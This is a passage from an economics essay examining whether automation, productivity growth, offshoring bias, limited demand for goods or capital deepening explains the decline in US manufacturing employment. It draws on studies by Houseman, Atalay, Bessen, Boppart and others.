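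A change in what factories make can have the same effect. Houseman describes a study of the furniture industry by the economist Thomas Holmes. Wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture takes a lot of skilled handwork, and between 1997 and 2007 imports from Asia closed most of the large American plants that made it. Holmes looked at two very large plants that survived. One made furniture for customers to assemble at home, which removed assembly work from the factory, and used machines to apply the finish. The other imported all its wooden furniture from China. It still made some sofas and chairs, but their fabric was cut and sewn in China.

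Output per worker could rise in both plants, but automation was part of the reason in only one, where leaving assembly to the customer also saved labour. A factory can also raise its output per employee by replacing some of its employees with workers from a cleaning company or temporary-work agency, because the statistics count those workers in services.

### Offshoring bias

Cheaper imported parts can raise measured productivity through an error in the price statistics. *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman, Kurz and colleagues, 2011) compares this error to a better-known problem with the consumer price index. When shoppers move from an expensive shop to a discount store, they pay less, but the index does not record a price cut because it tracks prices within each shop.

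Suppose a company buys 100 motors at $10 each and uses them in pumps that it sells for $3,000. Its value added is $2,000. It then starts buying half of its motors from a foreign supplier for $6 each. It still uses 100 motors but now pays $800 for them. Neither supplier has changed its price, so the official price index for motors stays flat, and statisticians infer from the smaller bill that the company used the equivalent of only 80 motors. They therefore calculate that real value added has risen to $2,200, or $3,000 minus $800. Value added per hour appears to have grown by 10 per cent, though the workers, the machines and the pumps they made have not changed.

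If each supplier's price is constant, the fall in the average price that the index misses is:

missed price fall = increase in the cheaper supplier's share of purchases × its discount

In the example this is 50 per cent × 40 per cent, or 20 per cent. The company does save money, which it may keep as profit, but it is an error to treat the lower price as a smaller quantity of parts.

Between 1997 and 2007 the imported share of the materials used by American manufacturers rose from just under 17 per cent to 25 per cent. Houseman and colleagues had no direct data on what manufacturers saved by switching from domestic suppliers, so they estimated the discount in several ways. In confidential BLS data, importers that added a supplier in a developing country paid on average 44 per cent less than they paid suppliers in advanced countries for the same type of product. For middle-income countries,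 such as Mexico, the discount was 28 per cent. Some of these differences may reflect lower quality, and a statistical adjustment for quality reduced the estimated discounts substantially. In most case studies and press reports, the saving on goods from China was 30 to 50 per cent.

Using a range of discounts, Houseman and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated growth in manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2007. With the computer industry left out, they attribute between 20 and 50 per cent of the measured growth to this error.

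Offshoring bias also helps explain why real value added in manufacturing has grown since 2000 while real gross output has not. Even at the top of the range, it would account for only about a third of the difference, and the bias was probably smaller after 2010, when imports were rising more slowly.

Gordon and Ryu avoid offshoring bias by measuring gross output per hour, which does not require a price index for parts. But this measure can mislead too, because it rises when a company starts buying parts it used to make. If the pump company had done this with its motors, its hours would have fallen while its gross output stayed at $3,000.

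The official BLS measure of labour productivity has a related problem. It counts the goods that leave the manufacturing sector, so it includes imported parts but excludes parts that one American factory sells to another. When the pump company replaces an Ohio supplier with a Chinese one, the output of American manufacturing is still $3,000 of pumps, but the Ohio workers' hours are no longer counted. Houseman and colleagues cite an estimate that imported materials accounted for 20 per cent of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity between 1997 and 2006.

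### The reversal after 2010

Official data show that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1987 to 2010 and then fell by 0.3 per cent a year from 2010 to 2023, according to Gordon and Ryu. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of 2010 as the dividing year. Factories cut hours by more than output in the recession of 2008–09, which raised productivity by 8.0 per cent in one year, and then started to rehire. Gordon and Ryu find that using 2005 instead reduces the slowdown by 0.6 percentage points.

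The change also appears in total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour, capital and bought-in inputs. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year in manufacturing from 1987 to 2009, compared with 0.9 per cent in the private economy. From 2009 to 2023 it fell very slightly in manufacturing but grew by 0.8 per cent a year in the private economy.

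Atalay and colleagues attribute nearly all of the earlier growth in manufacturing TFP, and nearly all of its later disappearance, to the computer and electronics industry. The industry's TFP grew by 7.4 per cent a year between 1997 and 2009 but by only 1.2 per cent a year afterwards, and its share of manufacturing output fell from 12.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.5 per cent in 2023. The industry would have added about 0.9 points a year to manufacturing's TFP growth at its earlier growth rate and 2000 share, but less than 0.1 points at its later growth rate and 2023 share.

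Labour productivity slowed much more widely than total factor productivity (TFP). On the official figures, growth in output per hour slowed by 3.6 percentage points after 2010 in all of manufacturing and by 2.9 points outside computers, so the computer industry accounts for only a small part of the slowdown. This is compatible with the TFP result because TFP outside computers had hardly grown before 2010. The earlier growth in output per hour there must have come mainly from increases in capital and bought-in inputs per hour of work, and most of the slowdown after 2010 came from slower growth in those inputs.

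### Consumer prices and producer prices

The slowdown could be overstated if the official price indexes miss some improvements in quality. Atalay and colleagues look for such errors by comparing two sets of official prices. BEA mainly uses producer price indexes to measure the real output of factories and consumer price indexes to measure the real purchases of households. BLS compiles both but makes more effort to adjust consumer prices for quality. It uses hedonic methods for 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer index, but for only three narrow categories in the producer index, two of which it added in 2016 and 2018.

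Consumer and producer price indexes can differ widely, as they do for televisions. Between 1997 and 2023, television prices fell by 15.4 per cent a year in the consumer data, while the producer price index for audio and video equipment, the industry that includes televisions, fell by 1.1 per cent a year. A set that cost $1,000 in 1997 would have cost less than $20 in 2023 at the same quality by the consumer figures, and about $750 by the producer figures. If a manufacturer's dollar sales had not changed, its real output would have increased more than fiftyfold using the consumer index and by a third using the producer index.

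Some of this difference has other causes. The producer index covers speakers and other video equipment as well as televisions, but consumer prices for those products also fell much faster than 1.1 per cent a year. Consumer prices include the retailer's margin, but Atalay and colleagues find that retail margins rose a little, so they do not seem to explain why consumer prices fell faster.

They repeat the comparison for 212 categories of consumer spending and treat the remaining gaps as missed quality improvements. Producer and import prices for durable goods, such as cars and appliances, rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the corresponding consumer prices. The error in productivity is smaller because manufacturers also buy parts and equipment whose quality the statistics understate. A computer maker whose chips are better than the official figures indicate is using more real input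 as well as producing more real output. After tracing these purchases between industries, Atalay and colleagues estimate that official figures understated annual TFP growth by 1.4 points in durable goods and 0.3 points in nondurables between 1997 and 2023. They put the understatement for manufacturing as a whole at 0.65 points, with several alternative assumptions giving 0.44 to 0.85.

The method assumes that the consumer indexes are more accurate. Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that consumer prices might overstate improvements in electronics, although the few detailed studies of individual products suggest the opposite. Leite disputes their result in *Are the prices right?* using international input-output tables, but the paper measures productivity for the world economy as a whole, which tests American price indexes only indirectly at best.

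If Atalay and colleagues are right, manufacturing productivity grew faster before 2009 than the official figures indicate, and the gains were less concentrated in computers. That supports one premise of the automation argument. But the additional growth consists of better products, which weakens the next premise, because better products do not necessarily take less work to make. People who never operate a production line do much of the design work. In 2023 production occupations made up only about a quarter of employment in computers and electronics, because much of the assembly had moved abroad.

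### What the corrections leave unexplained

Better price indexes raise measured productivity growth in recent years, but the slowdown remains. Atalay and colleagues find that corrected total factor productivity growth in manufacturing fell from 2.0 per cent a year in 1997–2009 to 0.5 per cent in 2009–23. The official figures had understated quality improvement slightly more in the earlier period.

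Gordon and Ryu reach a similar result for labour productivity. They use these price corrections for 18 industries and separate research on electronics prices for the computer industry. With the corrections, labour productivity grows by 0.7 per cent a year between 2010 and 2023 instead of falling by 0.3 per cent, but earlier growth rises by even more, so the slowdown widens from 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points. In *Markups and the Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Bridgman (2026) finds that correcting for another possible error, changes in the markup of prices over costs, also tends to make the slowdown larger.

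Even the corrected growth rate of 0.7 per cent is well below the roughly 1.5 per cent a year that the nonfarm business sector achieved between 2010 and 2025, so faster productivity growth in factories cannot explain why manufacturing's share of employment kept falling over that period. Some automation may still have taken place. Robots, for example, made up only 1.1 per cent of manufacturers' equipment investment in 2021, so weak demand or new regulations could easily have outweighed any productivity gains from them. Productivity can also rise without automation, so productivity figures are a poor guide to how much automation has occurred.

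The slowdown was also too widespread to blame on a few struggling companies. Growth in output per hour slowed after 2005 in all 19 industries that Gordon and Ryu examine. Lashkari and Pearce combine BLS data with the accounts of publicly traded manufacturers and compare the largest tenth of firms in each industry with the rest. Labour productivity growth fell to around zero after 2010 in manufacturing as a whole. It slowed in both groups of firms, in the four industries that had grown fastest before 2007 as well as in the others. The most productive firms did continue to improve, but they were too small to have much effect on the total.

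Lashkari and Pearce suspect that research has become less effective. Manufacturers increased spending on research and development, but a given increase came with a smaller gain in productivity than before 2007. Mismeasured prices may hide part of the benefit of research. *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation-Productivity Relationships* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) finds that correcting prices for quality roughly doubles the estimated effect of innovation on productivity growth. Gordon and Ryu also see diminishing returns to research, but they put more weight on imports, which they say stopped output growth a decade before productivity stalled.

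Labour productivity in manufacturing may now be recovering. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it grew by 0.1 per cent a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and by 0.4 per cent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025, including a rise of 3.3 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2025. But the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that labour productivity rose in only 39 of 80 manufacturing industries in 2025.

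## Fast productivity growth and limited demand for goods

Productivity growth reduces factory employment only if sales grow more slowly than productivity, so the argument that automation caused the job losses depends on how much more people buy when goods become cheaper.

Baumol (1967) set out the standard account in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, while trying to explain why universities, theatres and city services kept getting more expensive. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and those where it rises only occasionally. Manufacturers can keep reducing the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers do not care how many it took. A half-hour horn quintet still needs five players for half an hour, because their playing is what the audience wants.

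Baumol assumed that wages in factories and services rise together, because both hire from the same pool of workers. If factory wages and output per hour both rise by 2 per cent a year, the labour cost of each product stays the same. An orchestra that pays its musicians 2 per cent more each year for the same concert has higher costs every year. Services therefore keep getting more expensive relative to goods.

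Employment then depends on how customers divide their spending between goods and services. If they keep spending the same proportion of their money on each, each sector keeps its share of workers. If they instead keep buying the same quantity of services for every unit of goods, workers move steadily into services and manufacturing's share of employment approaches zero. Baumol, writing when the number of factory jobs was still rising, thought manufacturing might "absorb an ever smaller proportion of the labor force" unless people wanted many more goods as they grew richer.

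### Jobs and prices in a two-sector economy

In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2004) extended Baumol's idea to an economy with capital and any number of sectors. Simple algebra gives the main result when there are two sectors and labour is the only input.

If every worker earns the same wage and each price equals the labour cost of one unit, manufacturing's share of employment equals its share of nominal output. This is because each worker's output, in manufacturing or services, sells for exactly that worker's wage. If a factory worker earns $50,000 a year and makes 100 units, each unit costs $500 and the year's output sells for $50,000. If the worker learns to make 200 units, the price drops to $250 and the output still sells for $50,000.

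The elasticity of substitution describes how strongly buyers shift between goods and services when their relative price changes. With an elasticity of 0.6, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of goods raises the quantity of goods bought, relative to services, by about 0.6 per cent. Relative productivity here means output per factory worker divided by output per service worker. Because the relative price of goods falls as fast as relative productivity rises,

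goods sold ÷ services sold = constant × (relative productivity)^elasticity

Dividing both sides by relative productivity turns quantities into workers:

factory jobs ÷ service jobs = constant × (relative productivity)^(elasticity − 1)

If the elasticity is below one, the exponent is negative and factories lose workers relative to services, because extra sales make up for only part of the labour saved. If it is exactly one, the two effects cancel. If it is above one, factories gain workers relative to services.

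In a worked example, 31 per cent of workers start in factories, as in 1950, which is 0.45 factory jobs for each service job. If factory productivity grows 2 percentage points a year faster than service productivity for 70 years, it rises fourfold relative to service productivity.

| Elasticity | Goods sold relative to services | Factory jobs per service job | Factory share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
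| 0 | unchanged | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.6 | × 2.3 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 1 | × 4 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 1.5 | × 8 | 0.90 | 47% |

The actual share was about 8.5 per cent in 2019. An elasticity of zero reproduces most of the decline, and an elasticity of 0.6 reproduces about half of it.

With an elasticity of zero, factory output grows at the same rate as service output, while manufacturing's shares of employment and nominal output both fall by two thirds. This account therefore predicts the fall in manufacturing's share of nominal GDP. The fall does not prove the account, because losing sales to imports would also have lowered that share.

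The formula implies a much smaller change in the number of factory jobs. Nonfarm employment grew from about 45 million in 1950 to 151 million in 2019, and 10 per cent of 151 million is 15 million factory jobs, slightly more than the 14 million in 1950. So even if buyers had been completely unwilling to substitute, a steady productivity lead of 2 points a year would have left the number of jobs roughly unchanged.

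The number of factory jobs falls when total employment stops growing, as it did between 2000 and 2009. In that period, a lead in productivity growth of 2 percentage points a year would have removed about 300,000 factory jobs a year, half the actual loss. The larger lead that Houseman found for 2000–07 would raise the estimate to between 400,000 and 570,000 a year, depending on whether it includes computers, but imports may have produced part of that lead.

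Ngai and Pissarides add that factories make machinery as well as consumer goods. Jobs in making machinery depend on the share of its income that the country invests. If that share is stable, those jobs remain a stable share of employment, so manufacturing's share never falls to zero.

### How buyers responded to cheaper goods

Lawrence (2017), in *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth*, compared American spending on goods with spending on services and structures between 1947 and 2016, including purchases by businesses and government. The relative price of goods fell by about three quarters (136 log points, where a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm), and the relative quantity nearly doubled (66 log points). Spending on goods relative to services and structures therefore halved. If prices alone caused the change in quantity, the elasticity was 66 ÷ 136, or about 0.5.

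Lawrence also shows that relative prices and relative productivity moved closely together from 1970 to 2010, as they should if prices follow costs. This support is weaker than it appears because statisticians use the same price indexes to calculate real output, and therefore productivity. He acknowledges that an error in these indexes would move both series together.

Marquis and Trehan (2005), in *Relative Productivity Growth and the Secular “Decline” of U.S. Manufacturing*, found that demand for goods relative to services barely responded to prices. They studied the private economy from 1950 to 2006, excluding construction and housing. The price of consumer goods fell by 1.9 per cent a year relative to services, yet households' consumption of goods grew no faster than their consumption of services. They concluded that the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. A second method, which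 also used production data, gave an estimate of 0.36, but its standard error of 1.45 makes it compatible with anything from zero to about three.

Rising incomes could produce the same pattern if people spend a larger share of their money on services as they grow richer. Marquis and Trehan tried to separate the two explanations by looking at what happened after about 1967, when productivity in goods production began to grow faster relative to services. If buyers respond to prices, the quantity of goods relative to services should then have grown faster too. The table converts their quarterly averages to annual rates.

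| Goods relative to services, change per year | 1950–66 | 1967–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of investment goods | −1.1% | −3.4% |
| Employment | −0.6% | −3.2% |
| Output | −0.5% | +0.8% |
| Price of consumer goods | −1.6% | −2.1% |
| Quantity consumed | −0.3% | −0.8% |

Neither change in quantities was statistically significant, and Marquis and Trehan take this as further evidence for an elasticity of zero. But the test has little power. The relative price of consumer goods fell only 0.5 percentage points a year faster after 1967, so an elasticity of 0.6 would have raised the growth of relative consumption by 0.3 points, too little to detect in such variable data. The output figures fit an elasticity of 0.6 fairly well, since the price of investment goods fell 2.2 points a year faster and relative output grew 1.3 points faster. The employment figures fit an elasticity of zero better, because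 the decline in relative employment accelerated at least as much as the decline in price.

### Rising incomes

In *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model*, Boppart (2013) estimated the effects of prices and incomes together. Goods fell from 60 per cent of American household spending in 1946 to 34 per cent in 2011, while their price relative to services fell by 1.6 per cent a year. In any year, richer households spend a smaller share of their money on goods than poorer ones. Households in the same year face roughly the same prices, so Boppart used these differences to isolate the effect of income.

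Boppart's data covered about 165,000 households, most of them for less than a year. A household that happened to buy a car in that time would look unusually rich and unusually fond of goods, so he used earnings to predict each household's normal spending. He found that a household with 10 per cent more to spend buys about 7.8 per cent more goods.

Boppart then calculated how strongly buyers must respond to prices for the two effects together to match the national trend. The resulting elasticity of substitution approaches 0.6 over time. He inferred it from the part of the trend that the income effect doesn't explain, so anything else that reduced spending on goods would distort it. Population ageing may be one such factor, since households with more elderly members spend a smaller share on goods in his data.

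On these estimates, falling relative prices accounted for 44 per cent of the shift away from goods in 1946 and 53 per cent in 2011, and rising incomes accounted for the rest. In the worked example, an elasticity of 0.6 reduced the factory share from 31 to 20 per cent. An equal effect from rising incomes would reduce it further, to 13 per cent. An elasticity of zero with no income effect gives a similar share, 10 per cent, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using national totals.

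If the elasticity is zero, faster productivity growth in factories can explain nearly the whole shift. If Boppart is right, it explains only about half, and higher incomes explain the rest. Productivity growth anywhere in the economy can raise incomes. Better software in banks, for example, could make people richer and lead them to spend more on restaurants and health care, which would reduce the factory share of employment even if nothing changed inside factories.

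### The slowdown after 2010

If fast productivity growth had been shrinking manufacturing's share, slow growth should have stopped or reversed the decline. Lawrence finds that this roughly happened after 2010. Manufacturing prices had fallen by 2.1 per cent a year relative to the GDP deflator since 1997, but they rose slightly faster than the deflator between 2010 and 2016. Goods fell from 36.5 to 32.8 per cent of total American spending between 2000 and 2008, but were still at 32.9 per cent in 2016. Manufacturing's share of employment fell by 0.29 percentage points in six years, less than it had typically fallen in a single year before. The trade deficit in manufactured goods grew from $412 billion to $639 billion, so a better trade balance does not explain the slower decline.

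This explanation fits the data less well over a longer period. With an elasticity of 0.6, the fall in manufacturing's relative productivity that ITIF reports for 2010 to 2025 should have raised manufacturing's share of employment by about a tenth, but the share fell by about a tenth, from roughly 9 to 8 per cent. Relative prices cannot explain the difference, though rising incomes or imports might.

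### Farming, textiles, steel and cars

Economists often compare manufacturing with farming. The Chicago Fed's *How should we gauge manufacturing's importance?* (2006) reports that farms employed close to half of American workers before the twentieth century and about 3 per cent by the time of writing, yet Americans ate better. People want only so much food, however cheap it becomes. Some observers reject the comparison because manufacturers paid for 44 per cent of the country's research and development in 2001, which benefited many other industries. That is a good reason to consider manufacturing important, but it does not affect the argument about employment.

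The nineteenth century is harder to explain with this theory, because factories had faster productivity growth than farms and still gained workers. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, cites estimates that output per hour in growing corn, oats and wheat rose by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the middle of the century and its end. He calculates that it rose by 3.0 per cent a year in cotton textiles and steel. With an elasticity below one, workers should have moved from the mills to the farms, but employment in textiles and steel rose sharply. Over the century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of work.

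Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. When cloth was expensive, most people could afford only essential clothing. A lower price allowed them to buy a second set of clothes, and a still lower one made curtains affordable. As long as many such uses were out of reach, each price cut brought in a lot of new sales. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further cuts made little difference. He estimates the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent, near the beginning and end of each industry's history:

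| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Higher productivity adds jobs when the price elasticity of demand is above one and removes them when it is below one. Elasticity fell over time in cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles, so all three industries gained workers for decades and later lost them. Bessen measured output mainly in yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles, so the quality adjustments that complicate the figures for computers have very little effect on these results.

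The number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in textiles between 1950 and 2011, and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile losses and 80 per cent of the steel losses to rising productivity without a matching rise in demand. For textile losses after 1995, the figure is only 35 per cent. Foreign competition ruined the American clothing makers who had bought the mills' cloth, although relatively little foreign cloth entered the country.

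Bessen's model closely fits more than a century of data, but the fit alone cannot show that lower prices, rather than higher incomes or changing habits, drove demand. Productivity and consumption both followed fairly smooth trends, and Bessen found that the calendar year predicted consumption of textiles and steel almost as well as productivity did.

Bessen has better evidence for the role of prices. Between 1810 and 2011, real GDP per person rose thirtyfold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell accordingly. Consumption of cloth, steel and cars also rose sharply after the power loom reached American textile mills in 1814, the Bessemer process reached the steel industry in 1856, and Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

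Manufacturing as a whole followed a similar pattern, rising and later declining. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) present a model consistent with this pattern, in which demand depends on both prices and incomes. They estimated it with data on American and Indian households and on 39 countries.

If demand for manufactures is now close to saturation and demand for many services is not, the same technology should reduce employment more in factories than elsewhere. Bessen tested this by comparing computer use at work in different industries from 1984 to 2007. Computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and job growth of about 1 per cent a year in other industries. Adjusting for imports barely changed the result. After he allowed for permanent differences between industries, both associations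 were negative, but they still differed clearly.

Elasticities also depend on how broadly one defines the product. Lawrence points out that a Toyota is a close substitute for a Honda, but cars as a group are a poorer substitute for trains or buses, and manufactured goods as a whole are an even poorer substitute for services. A company that raises its productivity may therefore take sales from its rivals and hire more people, even if the same improvement in every factory would reduce employment.

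### Trade, shops and the causes of productivity growth

Baumol, Ngai and Pissarides, and Marquis and Trehan all describe a closed economy, in which every good is made domestically. Marquis and Trehan recognise that a steady ratio of manufacturing output to GDP could hide two opposite changes. If lower prices lead Americans to buy 140 units instead of 100, and imports supply the other 40, domestic output stays the same, and an economist who looked only at output would wrongly conclude that the lower price had not increased demand.

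Trade can also make demand more elastic. Lawrence cites the economist Kiminori Matsuyama's point that a small country can sell almost anything it makes at world prices, so faster productivity growth may add factory jobs. The United States is too large to fit this description, but some of its industries may come close.

Lawrence defends the closed-economy account by noting that manufacturing's share of employment began to fall in the 1950s, when trade was still small, and kept falling at a similar pace as trade grew. The 2004 *Economic Report of the President*, cited by the Chicago Fed, calculated that with balanced trade this share would have been 14 per cent in 2000 instead of 13. The calculation stops just before the largest losses of factory jobs.

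Spending on goods is also an imperfect measure of demand for factory work. The price of a shirt includes the cost of growing the cotton and of shipping, storing and selling the shirt, as well as sewing it. Lawrence's figures reflect demand for manufacturing value added only if manufacturing's share of the price of goods stays constant.

All these models take productivity growth as given, but when plants close, it can be a result of job losses rather than their cause. Bessen considers the related possibility that firms facing strong demand bring in less productive workers and equipment. His statistical tests show weak signs of such a problem for textiles and cars.

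The formula does not depend on why productivity rose. Limited demand can therefore explain why productivity growth reduced manufacturing's share of employment, but it is not evidence that automation caused the productivity growth.

Baumol left out every cost except labour, and Ngai and Pissarides assume that all sectors use the same amount of capital per worker. Under either assumption, manufacturing's share of employment should have fallen in proportion to its share of nominal GDP, leaving factories with about 11.7 per cent of jobs around 2020 instead of 8.5 per cent. Weak demand for goods cannot explain this gap, which comes from a rise in the dollar value of each factory worker's output relative to that of other workers. This rise could have happened if factories had added machinery faster than other employers.

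## More capital per worker

Capital deepening, a rise in capital per hour worked, may be one reason the relative dollar value of each factory worker's output rose 40 per cent.

### Growth accounting

Economists measure the effect of extra capital with a method called growth accounting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides productivity growth into three parts:

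labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + contribution of workforce skills

Capital includes equipment, buildings, software, research and development (R&D), inventories and land. Capital's share is the part of income that goes to owners instead of employees. It is the weight because, in a competitive market, the income from a machine should roughly equal what the machine adds to output. If capital's share is 35 per cent, 1 per cent more capital should add about 0.35 per cent to output. BLS estimates the skills term from changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce.

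Suppose capital per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and capital's share is 0.35. Capital deepening then contributes 0.35 × 3, or about 1 percentage point a year. If labour productivity grows by 2.5 per cent and a better-educated workforce contributes 0.2 points, the other 1.3 points are TFP growth. TFP is a remainder, so it includes new technology and better management, but also shifts of production between firms and any errors in the data.

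### Three ways to double capital per hour

Capital deepening, meaning a rise in capital per worker, can happen without automation. Suppose ten machinists each run one lathe, and the workshop's owner buys each of them a second, identical lathe so that they can load one while the other cuts. Capital per hour worked doubles and output per hour rises, but the machinists still do all the tasks they did before. If there are enough orders, the owner may want to hire more machinists.

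The owner could instead replace each lathe with one that costs twice as much and loads, cuts and measures parts unattended. Capital per hour also doubles in this case, but machines have taken over tasks from people, and two machinists may be enough for the whole shop. The capital statistics are the same in both cases until the owner starts dismissing people. Automation can also happen with almost no change in those statistics. If a new control program lets the old lathes run unattended, the owner spends very little on capital, and most of the gain appears as TFP.

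The ratio can also double when a firm buys no new equipment. If orders fall by half and the owner dismisses five of the ten machinists, ten lathes remain for five people. Output per worker is unchanged, but with a capital share of 0.35, growth accounting attributes a 27 per cent rise in productivity to the extra capital per worker and records an offsetting fall of about a fifth in TFP. A rise in capital per hour is therefore not proof that machines replaced workers, because layoffs alone can cause it. BLS notes that hours vary more than capital in the short run, which makes the ratio volatile over the business cycle.

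### Capital per hour in factories

Falling hours explain much of the rise in capital per hour in American factories. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends in Manufacturing* (2020) with the 2026 figures for all private nonfarm business, which includes manufacturing. All figures are percentage changes per year.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
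| Manufacturing: capital | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Manufacturing: hours | −0.1 | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Manufacturing: capital per hour | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Private nonfarm business: capital | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Private nonfarm business: hours | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Private nonfarm business: capital per hour | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Capital per hour grew faster in factories than in business generally in all three periods because factories were cutting hours. Their capital grew more slowly than in business generally. The clearest case is 2000–07, when growth in factories' capital fell by more than half but capital per hour still rose faster than before. If hours had changed at the same rate as in the 1990s, capital per hour would have grown by 1.6 per cent a year instead of 4.7.

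Plant closures probably exaggerate the ratio further. Statisticians estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting assumed wear, so the looms in a closed mill can still be counted years after the weavers have left.

The next table shows how much capital contributed to labour productivity growth in manufacturing, in percentage points a year. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

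| | 1987–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bought-in inputs per hour | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Workforce skills | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Labour productivity | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

These contributions are smaller than a capital share of 0.35 would give, because BLS includes most purchased inputs when it measures manufacturing's output and weights capital by its share of all costs, a little over 0.2. Gullickson (1995), in *Measurement of productivity growth in U.S. manufacturing*, explains that BLS uses this method because materials and business services made up 40 to 80 per cent of costs, depending on the industry, and because many improvements in production save materials as well as labour. Statistical process control, for example, reduces the number of rejected parts.

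Capital deepening, or more capital per hour worked, accounted for about a fifth of labour productivity growth between 1990 and 2007, much less than either total factor productivity or bought-in inputs. It contributed 1.0 percentage point in 2000–07, of which about two thirds of a point came from the faster fall in hours.

Much of this capital was not machinery. R&D contributed 0.3 of the 0.6 points in 2007–19, a period when Lashkari and Pearce find that research was yielding less. Information-processing equipment contributed almost nothing. Other machinery, buildings, land and inventories together contributed 0.2 points.

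More recent figures show even less connection between capital and productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), manufacturing's capital grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024 while its output fell by 0.8 per cent a year. In 2024 capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth, nearly as much as in 2000–07, yet labour productivity fell by 0.9 per cent.

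### Replacing labour with capital

When wages rise relative to the cost of equipment, firms tend to buy more equipment per worker, and BLS describes rising labour costs as an incentive to automate. The capital–labour elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms respond. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use about 0.7 per cent more capital per worker.

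This elasticity determines what happens to labour's share, the part of value added that goes to employees as pay and benefits. If technology does not change,

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (wage ÷ cost of capital)^(elasticity − 1)

Below one, firms cannot easily avoid expensive labour, so higher relative wages raise labour's share. Above one, firms replace so much labour that its share falls. At exactly one, the two effects cancel. Suppose labour's share starts at 61 per cent and wages double relative to the cost of capital:

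| Capital–labour elasticity | Capital per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 1.6 | 66% |
| 1 | × 2 | 61% |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | 53% |

Using census data, Kehrig and Vincent (2020) calculate in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* that labour's share in American manufacturing fell from 61 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012. Most of the fall came after the early 1980s.

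The fall in labour's share matters for the unexplained 40 per cent because value added per worker equals pay per worker divided by labour's share. If the average factory worker costs $60,000 a year and labour's share is 61 per cent, value added per worker is about $98,000. If the share is 41 per cent, value added per worker is about $146,000, or 49 per cent more, with no change in pay. Labour's share also fell in other industries, though generally by less, so manufacturing's relative gain was smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap. More capital per worker can help explain the gap on its own only if it lowers labour's share, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one.

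Oberfield and Raval (2012) put the elasticity for American manufacturing at about 0.7 and found it had been stable since 1970. With that value, cheaper equipment should have raised labour's share. By the formula above, wages would have had to fall by more than 90 per cent relative to the cost of capital to bring labour's share down to 41 per cent. A later version of the paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2012), rules out faster capital accumulation as the cause.

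This is evidence against the theory that factories simply bought more machines as machines got cheaper, but not against automation, because automation changes the technology that the formula holds constant. A lathe that runs unattended can reduce labour's share whatever the elasticity of substitution between ordinary lathes and machinists.

### Plants with a low labour share

Kehrig and Vincent examined the labour share at individual plants, using about 1.7 million records from censuses taken every five years. The median plant's labour share rose by about three percentage points between 1967 and 2012, while the share for manufacturing as a whole fell by twenty points.

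Suppose three plants each have value added of $100 and pay their workers $60. Later, two of them pay $62 out of $100, and the third has value added of $200 but still pays $60. The median labour share has risen from 60 to 62 per cent, but the share for all three plants together has fallen to 46 per cent ($184 out of $400). Something similar happened in manufacturing, where by 2012 half of all value added came from plants with a labour share below 32 per cent. Employment shifted towards those plants much less than value added did.

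Kehrig and Vincent found that the fall in manufacturing's labour share came from plants whose labour share dropped while they were growing. They also tested other explanations. If large plants had cut their labour shares, most of the fall should remain when each plant keeps its 1982 weight in the total. Among plants that survived throughout, holding the weights fixed gives a fall of only 4 points between 1982 and 2012, against an actual fall of 22. Plants that already had low labour shares did not take over their industries either.

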